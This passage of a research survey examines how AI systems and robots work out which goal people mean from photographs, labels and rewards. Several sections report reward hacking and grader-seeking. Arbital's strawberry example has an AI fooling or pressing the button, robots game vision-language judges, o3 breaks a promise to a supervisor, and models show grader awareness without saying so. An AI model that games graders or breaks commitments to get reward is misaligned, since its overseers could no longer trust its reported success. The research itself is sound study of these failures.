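Cai and colleagues object that pictures of this kind leave out spatial context, and that small objects in the background can make the target unclear. A mask indicates the object while the rest of the picture shows where it is, so there is no need to choose between a close-up and a wide view. Cai and colleagues overstate the case when they say that the object often has to dominate the frame, giving 70% coverage as an example. Krantz and colleagues' rules require 70% of the object to be visible, but the object can be quite small in the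 picture.

The first system Krantz and colleagues trained succeeded in only 5.5% of trials in unfamiliar homes. By January 2026, *VLingNav* reported 60.8% on the benchmark, slightly above the 60.2% of UniGoal, an earlier system. UniGoal uses a separate program to match details between the goal picture and the camera's view, whereas VLingNav relies on its own model.

Much of the task's difficulty comes from lookalikes. In *Personalized Instance-based Navigation Toward User-Specific Objects in Realistic Environments* (2024), removing other objects of the same category improved one system's result by about 8 points. That system compared objects using DINOv2, a general image network, and it was hard to find a similarity threshold that separated a person's own object from others of its kind.

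Some newer systems include the distinction in their instructions. *STEGNav* (2026) prompts a model to judge whether a candidate is "the same physical instance" as the object in the reference image.

*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for selecting objects in pictures that can treat a mark as picking out either one object or a kind of object, but the person or program using it has to choose which. If someone draws a box round one dog as an example, SAM 3 selects every dog in the picture. In SAM-2, the version that produced the masks for ROCKET-2, the same box selects only that dog. SAM 3 has separate components for the two jobs, because a detector that looks for all dogs should ignore which dog is which, while a tracker has to tell them apart.

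### Robots that take "my cup" to mean any cup

Many robot policies recognize kinds of object much better than individual objects. Lee, Mo and Han (2025), in *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting*, put a person's own object on a table with two lookalikes and asked a robot to select, for example, "my slipper". The policy π0.5 chose correctly in 30% of trials, about the same as chance.

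The solution uses about five photographs of the person's cup. The system finds every cup in the scene, matches each photograph to the cup it most resembles, and selects the cup with the most matches. It then tints that cup red in the robot's camera image and changes the instruction from "my cup" to "the red cup". The policy still looks for a kind of object, but now only one object is of that kind. With this method, π0.5 chose correctly in 80% of trials.

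Another method learned a new word for the object from the photographs and gave it to the policy. The underlying model could then answer questions about recognizing the object with over 95% accuracy, but the robot selected it in only 40–55% of simulated trials, so recognizing the right object did not reliably lead the robot to act on it.

In other simulated tests, the robot succeeded in 83.5% of trials with a tint, but in only 28% to 36% with points, arrows or numbered markers. Lee and colleagues explain that those marks show where to act, whereas the robot has to identify which object to follow throughout the movement. The policy's training probably also contributed, because the policy had learned words for colours and may have seen few drawn arrows.

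Because the system processes each camera's image separately, it can tint one cup in one view and a different cup in another. The instruction then refers to one red cup, but the images show two. Such inconsistencies accounted for about half of the failures with the real robot.

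## Whether the learner aims at the thing shown or at the signal

If software tints the owner's cup red and a robot goes to the red cup when asked to fetch "my cup", the robot could be following the cup or the tint. The owner can't tell which as long as the software tints the right cup. The same doubt arises about any system that learns from labels or rewards, because a person with a button, a program that scores pictures, or something else has to produce them. The system could learn to pursue the label or reward instead of the thing it stands for.

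### A strawberry on a pedestal

*Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, illustrates the problem with an example in which people want an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. During training, one person puts various objects on the pedestal, and another presses a button when she sees a strawberry there. Later the AI will have to supply the object itself.

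A chain of causes leads to each positive label:

strawberry farm → strawberry → strawberry on the pedestal → the watcher sees it → she judges that it is a strawberry → she presses the button

The trainers mean the strawberry, but they can point to it only by way of the watcher's judgment and her finger, so the button press is a deferred ostension in Quine's sense. In nearly all the training cases, it makes no difference which link of the chain the AI takes as its goal. The links come apart if the watcher slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal, or if the AI finds ways to get a positive label without a strawberry:

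| What happens | Is a strawberry there? | Does the watcher think so? | Does something press the button? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real strawberry is on the pedestal | yes | yes | yes | positive |
| The watcher slips while a scarf is there | no | no | yes | positive |
| The AI makes a convincing plastic strawberry | no | yes | yes | positive |
| The AI builds a small robot that presses the button | no | no | yes | positive |

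"Something presses the button" matches every label, because the label is the button press. It also covers everything about strawberries that leads the watcher to press. A concept from earlier in the chain can't account for errors that arise later in it, so nothing about strawberries explains the scarf. Arbital concludes that an AI that understands people and buttons well enough will always find the most accurate account of its labels at the end of the chain. An AI that understands only strawberries can't form that account, so the problem might first appear in a system that behaved well in development and then learned more. This AI would have the category of button presses exactly right, whereas the worry in the smiley-face dispute was that a machine would draw a category's boundaries in the wrong place.

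An AI that was unsure what its trainers meant might run experiments to find out. If it pressed the button itself while the pedestal was empty, it would receive a positive label. It would receive another if it showed the watcher a convincing plastic strawberry. Because the results reach the AI through the button, they would support the interpretation that the goal is to get the button pressed, however many experiments it ran. Giving a third person an override would only add another step between the strawberry and the label, since the AI could fool or bypass that person too.

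Arbital considers several remedies, including a conservative AI that would copy the training cases as closely as it could, for example by buying the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket. An AI could also describe the rival concepts to its trainers and ask which they meant, as long as they judge the description instead of pressing the button on a real trial.

Designers might instead forbid the AI to explain the labels through the watcher or the button, so that it must learn a direct relation between the object and the label. But the AI might still learn properties of the object so complicated that together they describe whatever would fool the watcher. Designers could respond by capping the complexity of the strawberry concept once it works well enough, or by making the AI store everything about the watcher in a separate part of its model. To compare such methods, Arbital suggests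 a toy experiment in which a simulated labeller makes regular mistakes and the learner gains new ways to reach the button only after training.

### A bridge and a video of a bridge

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, works through a similar case in *Stable Pointers to Value II*. Suppose engineers want to teach a system to build bridges by showing it examples. They train a classifier to recognize successful bridge-building in camera images, and reward the system when the classifier gives a positive result. The system can earn its reward by playing a video of bridge-building in front of the camera. The engineers can add television sets as negative examples, but they can't anticipate every trick, and the system keeps learning after the classifier is finished.

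The engineers could do better by having the system first build a model of the physical world by learning to predict what it will observe. The classifier would then sort states of that model instead of images. A video of a bridge involves a screen and no bridge, so the system could reject it because the bridge is missing, even if no training example included a screen. If the system's understanding of physics changed, the engineers could retrain the classifier on the same examples.

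Demski found that this still leaves a rival interpretation. "What people labelled as building a bridge", meaning the particular situations that they recorded and labelled for this system, fits the examples at least as well as "building a bridge". The engineers can't rule it out with another example, because the rival fits any example as soon as they label it, and to separate the two they would have to label the same example both yes and no.

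He suggests having people judge invented cases. The system could describe an imaginary world with bridges but no one to label them, and ask whether anyone there is building a bridge. The answer is yes under the intended concept and no under the rival. This works only if the system describes its concepts in terms that people understand, which Demski regards as a serious problem in itself.

Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, considered a system that learns a rich model of the world without labels, then needs only a few labelled examples to find the concept people have in mind. A planner would use that concept as its goal. Steiner pointed out that the examples are there because people chose them, so the designers are in a sense hoping that the system won't be clever enough to discover this. If it did, it might look for things that people would have chosen as examples if they had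 seen them. Such things could be persuasive without being good, like an advertisement. Steiner thought that the system should reason about what people intend by their examples, as Grice's audience does, but found little in the philosophy of reference that an engineer could turn into a procedure.

### Values that refer to someone's own model

Even a system that aimed at the thing shown rather than the label might have no concept that matches what the person cared about. Wentworth calls this *The Pointers Problem*. He imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world a genocide is taking place, but none of the pictures shows it, so the person ranks that world no lower than a peaceful one. Pictures of other worlds show mass graves, probably in news broadcasts, and the person ranks those worlds low, so the AI may conclude that people prefer genocides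 to stay out of the news.

If X stands for everything the person cares about and u(X) for how good it is, the ranking depends on

E[u(X) | pictures]

the value the person expects after seeing the pictures. An AI trained on the ranking can raise this number by choosing better pictures, while u(X) stays the same or falls. People want other people to be happy, including people they will never meet, and no picture or ranking has to reveal whether they are.

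X is also made up of what Wentworth calls latent variables, which are things in the person's own model of the world that they infer from what they see. Trees are an easy case, because any good predictor would notice that examining one tree helps in predicting others. Ghosts are harder, because someone may want real ghosts to be happy, but an accurate model of the world contains nothing the word could refer to. The AI may predict badly if it uses the person's model, but the person's values may be undefined in the AI's own model.

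This is hardly a problem today for a ring around a mug, because models trained on human text and photographs have some concept that corresponds to "mug", as they do for most common words. It matters more when someone gives a robot a photograph of a relaxed guest in an armchair and asks for that. The guest's comfort isn't in the pixels, and the robot's closest concept to comfort might be a posture.

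### Whether the best fit wins

The strawberry argument assumes that a learner settles on the concept that best fits its labels. But learners also favour simple concepts, which can keep them on "strawberry" for a while. Suppose the watcher labels 1,000 objects and makes 5 mistakes. An AI could conclude that the button means "strawberry" and that one label in 200 is a mistake. This account doesn't predict which labels are mistakes, so reproducing all the labels takes about 45 extra bits. A learner that prefers the shortest overall description should adopt a more elaborate account only if specifying it takes fewer than 45 extra bits, or about six typed characters.

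The protection weakens as labels accumulate. With a million labels and the same rate of mistakes, the simple account needs about 45,000 extra bits. By then the AI may also have built a detailed model of the watcher for other purposes, and referring to that model could take very few bits.

The order of learning matters too, because training adjusts what a network already does rather than searching through every possible concept. Xie and Alanwar's robot ignored the coloured squares in its training pictures, but the instructions it already followed fitted just as well, so training didn't push it to switch. A long series of mislabelled scarves would push a learner to switch.

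In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reward usually shapes a system without becoming its aim. If someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, each press strengthens whatever computation led to the action, and early in training that computation concerns rubbish and bins. By the time the robot learns that the button changes it, it already wants rubbish in bins. It can foresee that pressing the button itself would turn it into a robot that presses buttons instead of binning rubbish, so it has a reason to stay away from the button.

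Turner also answered the point that training selects for high reward. If the robot gets reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects as strongly for reaching red things as for reaching the goal. On this view, the button has no advantage over the other candidate goals. That seems right when they all earn the same reward. In the scarf case, however, a system that predicts the watcher's mistakes will earn slightly more than one that doesn't.

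Turner limited the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, without building a model of what will earn reward. The writer Gwern Branwen, quoted in *When is reward ever the optimization target*, replied that such methods can produce a network that plans internally, and that this inner planner may aim at reward. In 2025, Turner acknowledged another difficulty, which language models raise. They are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning starts, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the beginning.

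That December, Turner's *2025-era "reward hacking" does not show that reward is the optimization target* still defended the main claim. Models had begun to exploit badly specified tasks, which people called "reward hacking", but Turner objected that a system can exploit a loophole without caring about reward. A commenter replied that models such as OpenAI's o3 seem to want to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what earns reward than to what people intended, so that tampering with the code that tests a solution seems to count. Such a goal lies between those that Turner distinguished, and it would be enough to cause trouble.

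The learner may also not have one clear goal. Arbital's *Goal-concept identification* defines a goal concept as whatever distinguishes the possible worlds an agent steers towards from the rest. According to the discussion below it, a separable goal is harder to identify in a trained policy network. Experiments can at least measure what such a network does when the signal and the task require different actions.

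### Robots rewarded for pictures

In an early example, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. A person repeatedly compared two short video clips of its behaviour and chose the better one, and the robot learned from a reward fitted to these choices. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot learned to hold its hand in front of the object, where from the camera's angle it looked like a grasp. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, but the robot still learned from a reward fitted to people's choices between clips.

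Vision-language models have since taken over much of the work of judging whether a robot has reached its goal, and robots trained on these judgments can still learn the intended task. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) trained agents on such a model's judgments alone and found that true success rose along with success as measured by the model. True success stayed lower than the model's measure, but it did not fall during the training tested.

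Later tests have found worse errors. *RoboReward* (2026) examined Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, on videos of real robots. The model gave five out of five to a robot that was holding a toy monkey above a towel, apparently without having put it down, and two out of five to a robot that had opened a drawer as asked.

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a policy on such judgments in a simulated task where a robot arm had to fit a nut into place. The reward from a vision-language model rose during training, but the robot did not complete the task in any of five runs. The model often classified the task as complete too early, in some tasks as soon as the robot had picked up the object. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, explain why errors of this type can do so much harm.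 In their simple example, a slight confusion in the reward between a step towards the goal and the goal itself leads to very poor results.

The solution that Gumbsch and colleagues propose is to rewrite the instruction given to the model. A second vision-language model looks at a few demonstrations and the first model's mistakes on them, and suggests a new wording. The method keeps the wording if it scores better, and weights avoiding false successes 100 times as heavily as recognizing true ones. On a task of moving a can, the judgments changed as follows:

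| | Original instruction | Rewritten instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished attempts judged successful | 26.1% | 0% |
| Finished attempts judged successful | 100% | 68.8% |

These figures probably make the wording look better than it is, because they come from the demonstrations used to choose it. But robots trained with the rewritten instructions also did better, including a real robot arm putting a lid on a pot. After about 100 attempts, the arm's success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction.

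Some of the best instructions were false. One described a blue stick as red, apparently because the robot's gripper affected how the stick looked to the model. An instruction can therefore produce good rewards by fitting the model's errors, and such an instruction may stop working when the camera or lighting changes.

### The wrong drawer

A more troubling failure can happen while a robot is improving. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The reward came from Robometer, a model that judges success from camera frames and a written instruction. For comparison, they trained other copies on a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, and on the simulator's own record of whether the middle drawer had opened. At the start, the robot opened the right drawer in 17.2% of trials and only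 the wrong one in 14.1%. Training changed these rates by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Source of reward | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's record | +13.9 | +1.6 |

When Luo and colleagues ran the policies on a real robot arm, training with Robometer raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%, while the rate after training on the simulator's record was 10%. All three policies would have looked good by success rate alone.

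Robometer did not prefer the wrong drawer. At the start it gave right-drawer attempts an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61. The average over all attempts was only 0.32, because most of them achieved little. Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for how common an outcome c becomes when training begins to push gently for a higher score r:

d log p(c) / d(1/β) = E[r | c] − E[r]

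Here p(c) is the share of attempts that end in c, and 1/β measures the strength of training. The right-hand side is the average score for attempts that end in c minus the average for all attempts. This difference is 0.32 for the correct drawer and 0.29 for the wrong one, so both shares grow at nearly the same rate, while the share of attempts that open neither drawer shrinks.

Under gentle training, then, the learner doesn't have to end up with the goal that fits best. A goal can become more common just by scoring better than the behaviour it replaces. Under stronger pressure, the result was closer to what the strawberry argument predicts. In a restricted version of the drawer task, one training method concentrated on the highest-scoring behaviour, and the learner came to choose mostly wrong drawers and succeeded less often.

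The robot's behavior before training also mattered. In another task, it had to stack a bright red cube on a block, with a similar cube nearby, and at first it chose between the cubes mostly by position. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions. When the wrong cube was in that position, training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. When the cubes were swapped, the rate fell from 18% to zero. Luo and colleagues had predicted both results from the robot's attempts before training.

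None of this requires the robot to know that Robometer exists, so the results fit Turner's account, in which reward strengthens behaviour without becoming the aim. The error was already present in the reward model, which recognized that a drawer had been opened but not which drawer the instruction named. Even when the instruction named the upper drawer, Robometer gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one.

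Luo and colleagues found a fix that needs no labels. After each attempt, they copied the simulated scene, put every object that the instruction didn't name back where it had started, and had Robometer score a new picture, so a robot that had opened the wrong drawer got no credit for it. Wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points, and in the stacking task wrong stacks disappeared while success rose from 19% to 82%. The fix works because the simulator records which object is which. With a marked photograph of a real kitchen, someone would first have to establish what the mark refers to.

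### Text models that consider their grader

Language models can represent the signal explicitly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a model that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

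One such answer says little about how a model usually behaves, and a model may recognize an obvious conflict as a test. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changes what models believe through further training. The researchers generated thousands of documents, such as fake news articles and memos, which said that OpenAI's automatic grader rewards one style of code and that its leadership wants the opposite style. They trained one copy of a model on these and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is

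gap = rate of the style when the grader wants it − rate when leadership wants it

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. This is a cue-conflict test that uses beliefs instead of colours and shapes. The two preferences must be opposed, because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too and adopt the style to please them.

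Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early stage to the late one, whether the documents set the grader against leadership, users or an invented European law. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. When the documents set two of those three alternatives against each other, the gap changed much less.

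They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, then could finish its task only by using it:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model had broken the promise about as often before it read any documents, so believing that finishing is rewarded didn't make it break the promise more. Believing that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. An engineer who saw only the 9% figure might have concluded that the model valued keeping promises.

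To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please a known party. The test identified the right party in most cases, though the model trained to please users often favoured the grader. They also tested a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. That training raised the model's average gap in the grader's favour from 33 percentage points to 86. In a second model, the same kind of training raised the gap only from 2 points to 15.

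The o3 results come from one training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that reward only strengthens habits, because the late model changed its behaviour to fit a new belief about what the grader wanted. In the strawberry example, this corresponds to learning to consider the watcher's judgment. The test doesn't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and it doesn't show that a model would seize the button.

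Models can also take account of a grader without saying so. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. The finding covers cases in which neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current models as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like an effort to score well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns against assuming that such a model is aiming for reward on its current task, since several similar aims are about as plausible. The model might instead aim to have training reinforce its behaviour, which coincides with getting high reward as long as training continues. Once a robot has left training and is in someone's kitchen with a photograph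 in which a mug is circled, there may be no grader, and these aims could lead to different actions.

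## Whether more examples, questions or reasons remove the ambiguity

A person who has given a robot a photograph with a mug circled in it can always take another photograph, answer a question from the robot, or explain why they want the mug there. Each of these can rule out some candidate goals, but only on the basis of features that a person or the robot has considered.

### What each new photograph rules out

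In the mug example, the ring left 32 candidate goals, which differ in whether they require a mug, the colour red, a left-pointing handle, a coaster underneath and a place at the table's centre. Suppose the person adds a second photograph of success, in which the handle points right and the mug and coaster are near the table's edge. This rules out every goal that requires a left-pointing handle or a central position, so 2^3 = 8 remain. Next they photograph the same mug beside its coaster and mark that picture as wrong. The only change is that the mug is no longer on the coaster, so the goal must require a coaster underneath. That leaves 4 goals, which are to have any object, any mug, any red object or a red mug on the coaster.

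The effect of a photograph depends on how many undecided features it changes. If n features are undecided and the new photograph differs from the original in k of them, a success shows that none of the k matters and leaves 2^(n−k) goals. A failure shows only that at least one of them matters, and leaves 2^n − 2^(n−k). With 8 goals left, the numbers are:

| Undecided features changed | Goals left if the photograph shows success | Goals left if it shows failure |
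|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 |

Each new picture of success should differ as much as possible from the earlier ones, while a picture of failure should differ as little as possible from a success. A hundred more photographs of the red mug on its coaster would not rule out any of the 8 goals, although under the size principle each one would make "red mug" more likely.

Someone who wants any mug on a coaster could narrow 32 possible goals to one with three well-chosen photographs. One would show success with a blue mug, its handle turned and its position changed. The other two would show near misses, one with the mug off the coaster and one with a jug on it. A robot that doesn't know the goal and shows the person one picture at a time would need five yes-or-no answers to be sure of identifying it, because no question is certain to rule out more than half of the remaining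 goals.

If the mug is empty in all of these photographs, they fit "an empty mug on a coaster" as well as "a mug on a coaster". Every other feature that never varied also doubles the number of descriptions that fit. The person can settle whether a feature matters with another photograph, but only after thinking of that feature. Taking pictures in several rooms on different days helps a little, because some features will vary by accident.

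*What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026) tests vision-language models on this kind of elimination. A model sees one picture of an invented animal with a particular shape, texture and pattern, and a few pictures of animals that don't count, then has to sort new pictures. In the first version, each wrong animal differs from the right one only in the feature that matters. In the second, each wrong animal rules out only one feature, so the model has to combine several. The open model Gemma 4 31B scored 0.71 on the first version and 0.62 on the second, where guessing scores 0.5. The difference was much smaller for GPT-6.1 Terra (0.90 and 0.87) and Gemini 4 Argon (0.91 and 0.90).

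The two stronger models gained more when Ogata and colleagues told them that a single shape, texture or pattern defined the animal. GPT-6.1 Terra's score rose from 0.71 to 0.89 and Gemini 4 Argon's from 0.75 to 0.90. Wittgenstein similarly remarked that the word "colour" helps a hearer learn "sepia" from a sample. But the models may have reasoned well without the hint and still scored badly, because a near miss that lacks only the right shape also fits the rule "this shape with this texture". A model therefore couldn't know whether to accept the same shape with a different texture.

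### Training on scenes that separate the goals

Engineers who train a robot in simulation can generate millions of scenes instead of choosing photographs. They usually vary the scenes at random, hoping that enough of them will distinguish the intended goal from other possible goals. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how many such distinguishing scenes are needed. They built three maze games for a simulated mouse, similar to games in which earlier agents had learned the wrong goal. In one, the mouse was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese that was usually in the top left corner. With random mazes, the mouse learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese unless about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In another game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough.

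Rare exceptions have little effect because they hardly change the average. If 1% of mazes separate the cheese from the corner, a mouse that always goes to the corner still earns about 99% of the possible reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore looked at regret in each maze:

regret = best reward possible in the maze − reward the mouse earns there

For this mouse, regret is zero in the ordinary mazes and large in the exceptions. Their method uses a second program, the adversary, to find mazes with high regret and trains the mouse on those. The aim is minimax regret, which means making the worst regret as small as possible. They proved that a policy within a small margin ε of that minimum is also within ε of the best possible reward on any mix of mazes from the same generator. Training for average reward has no such guarantee when the exceptions are rare enough.

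In the corner game, every tested version of the method learned to seek the cheese when 1% of mazes were exceptions. The best version could also edit mazes and was given the highest possible reward in each. It succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share of exceptions tested, down to one maze in 100,000. But the highest possible reward is usually unknown. When the same version had to estimate it from the mouse's own record, it did worse than random mazes in a game with keys and chests. The mouse seldom did well in the exceptional mazes by chance, so the estimates were too low.

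The method also needs a correct reward in the scenes that separate the goals. A simulator could put a blue mug and a red bowl in front of a robot, but somebody would have to decide which one earns the reward, and the ringed photograph doesn't settle that. Minimax regret can therefore make a learner adopt a goal that people have already worked out. Its success supports the view that a learner's biases decide which goal it adopts, since changing the mazes changed the goal while the reward stayed the same. It isn't evidence of what makes a goal the right one, because the designers had already written the right goal into the reward.

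### Learning several rules and choosing later

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) has the system learn more than one rule before choosing between them. In the paper's example, every cow in the labelled photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a rule about animals and a rule about backgrounds both fit. The method trains a network with two or more "heads", which share most of the network but give separate answers. Each head has to label the training photographs correctly. On a second, unlabelled collection, which includes some cows on sand, training pushes the heads' answers to be statistically independent. Disagreement alone isn't enough, because a head that always gives the opposite of another's answer is still using the same feature.

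A person then labels a few of the photographs on which the heads disagree most, and the system keeps the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds. In the labelled set, waterbirds always appeared over water and landbirds over land. They measured accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the system handled worst:

| System | Accuracy on the worst combination |
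|---|---|
| Two networks trained separately | 34.8% |
| The same two, with new labels to choose between them | 36.0% |
| Two heads trained to differ, with new labels to choose between them | 82.4% |

The separate networks had probably both learned the background, so choosing between them didn't help. Choosing between two heads with four new labels worked better than two methods that added 128 new labels to their training data. On pictures that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle, one label was enough to choose the right head. A person could also choose without any labels by looking at a heat map that showed one head using the digit and the other the vehicle.

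For the ringed mug, one head might learn "red" and the other "mug", and a single question about a blue mug would decide between them. But two heads can learn only two of the 32 goals, and the person can't choose a goal that neither has learned. The unlabelled photographs must also include scenes where one feature appears without the other. If every mug in the house is red and nothing else is, nothing in the photographs will make the heads differ.

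A newer method from Ogata and colleagues has a vision-language model do something similar in words. In separate steps, the model lists the features that might define the animal, removes those the wrong animals share, and applies what remains. This raised Qwen3-VL-32B's score on the invented animals from 0.55 to 0.69, compared with 0.60 when the model did every step in one answer. On photographs of newly described species and their closest relatives, the score stayed at 0.72. The relatives differ in small details, and a model can't list a feature it hasn't detected.

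Two ordinary networks both rely on the same misleading background, which fits the view that a network's biases determine what it learns from the examples. In the last step, a person chooses a head, which requires knowing which one does what they meant. The intention view explains why that choice can be correct or mistaken, but not why the right head was among the options.

### When machines ask and when they guess

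A robot that is unsure what a ring means could simply ask. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) describes most current robot policies as stuck in a "Listen-and-Act" pattern, and presents one that detects an ambiguous instruction and asks about it before moving. General vision-language models also tend to guess. Jang and Kim (2026), in *AQuA*, wrote questions about photographs, including some that could refer to many things in the picture, such as "What shape is this furniture?" in a room full of furniture. A model passed on these only if it asked which thing the person meant:

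| Model | Asked without guidance | Asked when told it could |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.9% | 30.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.9% | 46.1% |

These models date from 2025, and their successors may ask for clarification more often. A model with only 3 billion parameters asked in 86% of cases after Jang and Kim trained it on similar questions, so size was not the obstacle. With a one-sentence hint, it answered 80 of 100 such questions correctly, but GPT-5 wrote the hints, and a hurried person might be less clear. Some of its remaining errors came from choosing the most conspicuous thing in the picture. For example, when asked "What color is this?" about a scene with sky, rocks, grass and a horse, it gave the horse's colour.

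People don't fully agree on when a machine should ask for clarification. Jang and Kim showed crowdworkers 50 of the questions they thought called for it, and the majority agreed on only 32. Some crowdworkers would have listed the possible answers instead. The last stage of training the small model to ask made it ask more often when a question was needed, from 82% to 86% of the time, but lowered its score on questions with an obvious meaning from 92% to 77%.

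Questions interrupt the person, so a robot should ask only useful ones. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) repeatedly choose questions that divide the remaining objects efficiently and are easy for people to answer, until one object is left. A person may know at once whether they want the blue mug, but not whether they want the one 9 centimetres tall. In *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026), the robot first moves its camera, which may reveal what a single picture hides. It asks only if it has seen enough of the scene and still can't tell what the person intends.

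In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) give the robot a rule for deciding whether to act or ask for help. The robot generates several possible movements, predicts how each would turn out, and has a vision-language model describe the outcomes in words. The model then estimates how well each one matches the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. Because such models are often overconfident, Yuan and colleagues first test the model on tasks with known answers and set a cut-off that would have kept the right options in, say, 90% of those tasks. On a new task, the robot acts if only one outcome passes the cut-off. If several pass, it asks for clarification. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks a person to show it what to do. In ambiguous situations, this method did 30% better than trusting the model's first choice.

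The 90% figure holds only if new tasks resemble those used to set the cut-off. The robot can ask only about outcomes it has generated, so if all of its planned movements put an empty mug on the coaster, it will never ask whether the mug should be full.

Asking which object someone means may also be easier than asking what they want done with it. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask* (2025) trained models to handle ambiguous questions about pictures. Its smaller model scored about 35 when the question left the object unclear, 33 when it left the purpose unclear, and 39 when it contained spelling mistakes. The differences are small, but a ring leaves the purpose unclear much more often than the object.

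Questions work best if the intention view is right about most cases, because the person then has something in mind that the robot can find out. *CLARA* (2026) gives some support for this, since targeted questions led to results that were more consistent and closer to what users wanted. If the person had never considered the matter, though, they settle the goal by making a new decision when they answer.

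### Adding words or a drawn path

A person can answer some questions in advance by adding a sentence to the picture or demonstration. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee past a table, a laptop and a person. It considers five features, such as the distance to the laptop and the angle of the mug. Someone might want more of each feature, want less of it or not care, which gives 3^5 − 1 = 242 possible preferences, excluding the case where they don't care about any feature. A demonstration in which the arm takes a curved path fits many of these preferences.

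One method has a language model read the instruction and list which measurements of the scene matter. During training, the method randomly changes the other measurements and penalizes the robot's reward model if its score changes. An older method that treated the instruction as another input needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well.

Vague words and an ambiguous demonstration can also clarify each other. If someone says only "Stay away", a language model compares the demonstrated path with the shortest one to work out what the robot arm avoided. The model included the right instruction among its suggestions 76.4% of the time, and usually made only one suggestion. Its lists of what mattered still contained errors, and the robot learned poorly when Hwang and colleagues deleted everything marked irrelevant, so they used a penalty instead. In most of these tests, they had also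 chosen the five features, so an instruction only had to indicate which of them mattered.

This combination fits Wittgenstein's account well. A sentence such as "Stay away from the laptop" specifies what kind of thing the demonstration is about, as "number" does in "This number is called 'two'". This works because the language model has already learned how people use such sentences.

Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues, in *ICLR*, a 2026 study of robots that imitate a few demonstrations without further training, added something else, which they call visual reasoning. It is a line through five points on the camera image that shows where the gripper will go next. The robot sees these lines in the demonstrations and draws its own before each movement. In tests on a real arm, several tasks were always possible, so the robot had to work out from the demonstration which one was wanted:

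| Lines drawn | Poking an object | Moving an object to a container |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 23% |
| Only by the robot as it acts | 52% | 41% |
| In the demonstrations and by the robot | 72% | 60% |

More demonstrations helped much less. In a test with one task and ten trials per condition, the full system scored 55–65% with one demonstration, 70% with two and 65% with three. In 40–45% of its failures, it had drawn a line to the wrong place, so the lines also helped engineers see why it failed.

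These lines are not reasons in the ordinary sense. A line from a toy dumpling to a red box doesn't show whether the box matters because it is red, because it is a box or because of where it stands. Nguyen and colleagues also computed each line from later frames of the same demonstration, so it can't rule out any goal that the full recording left open. It makes one aspect of the recording easier for the network to use. The improvement is therefore good evidence that a learner's biases matter, but little evidence about whether explaining someone's purpose would help.

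### Whether reasons carry further than examples

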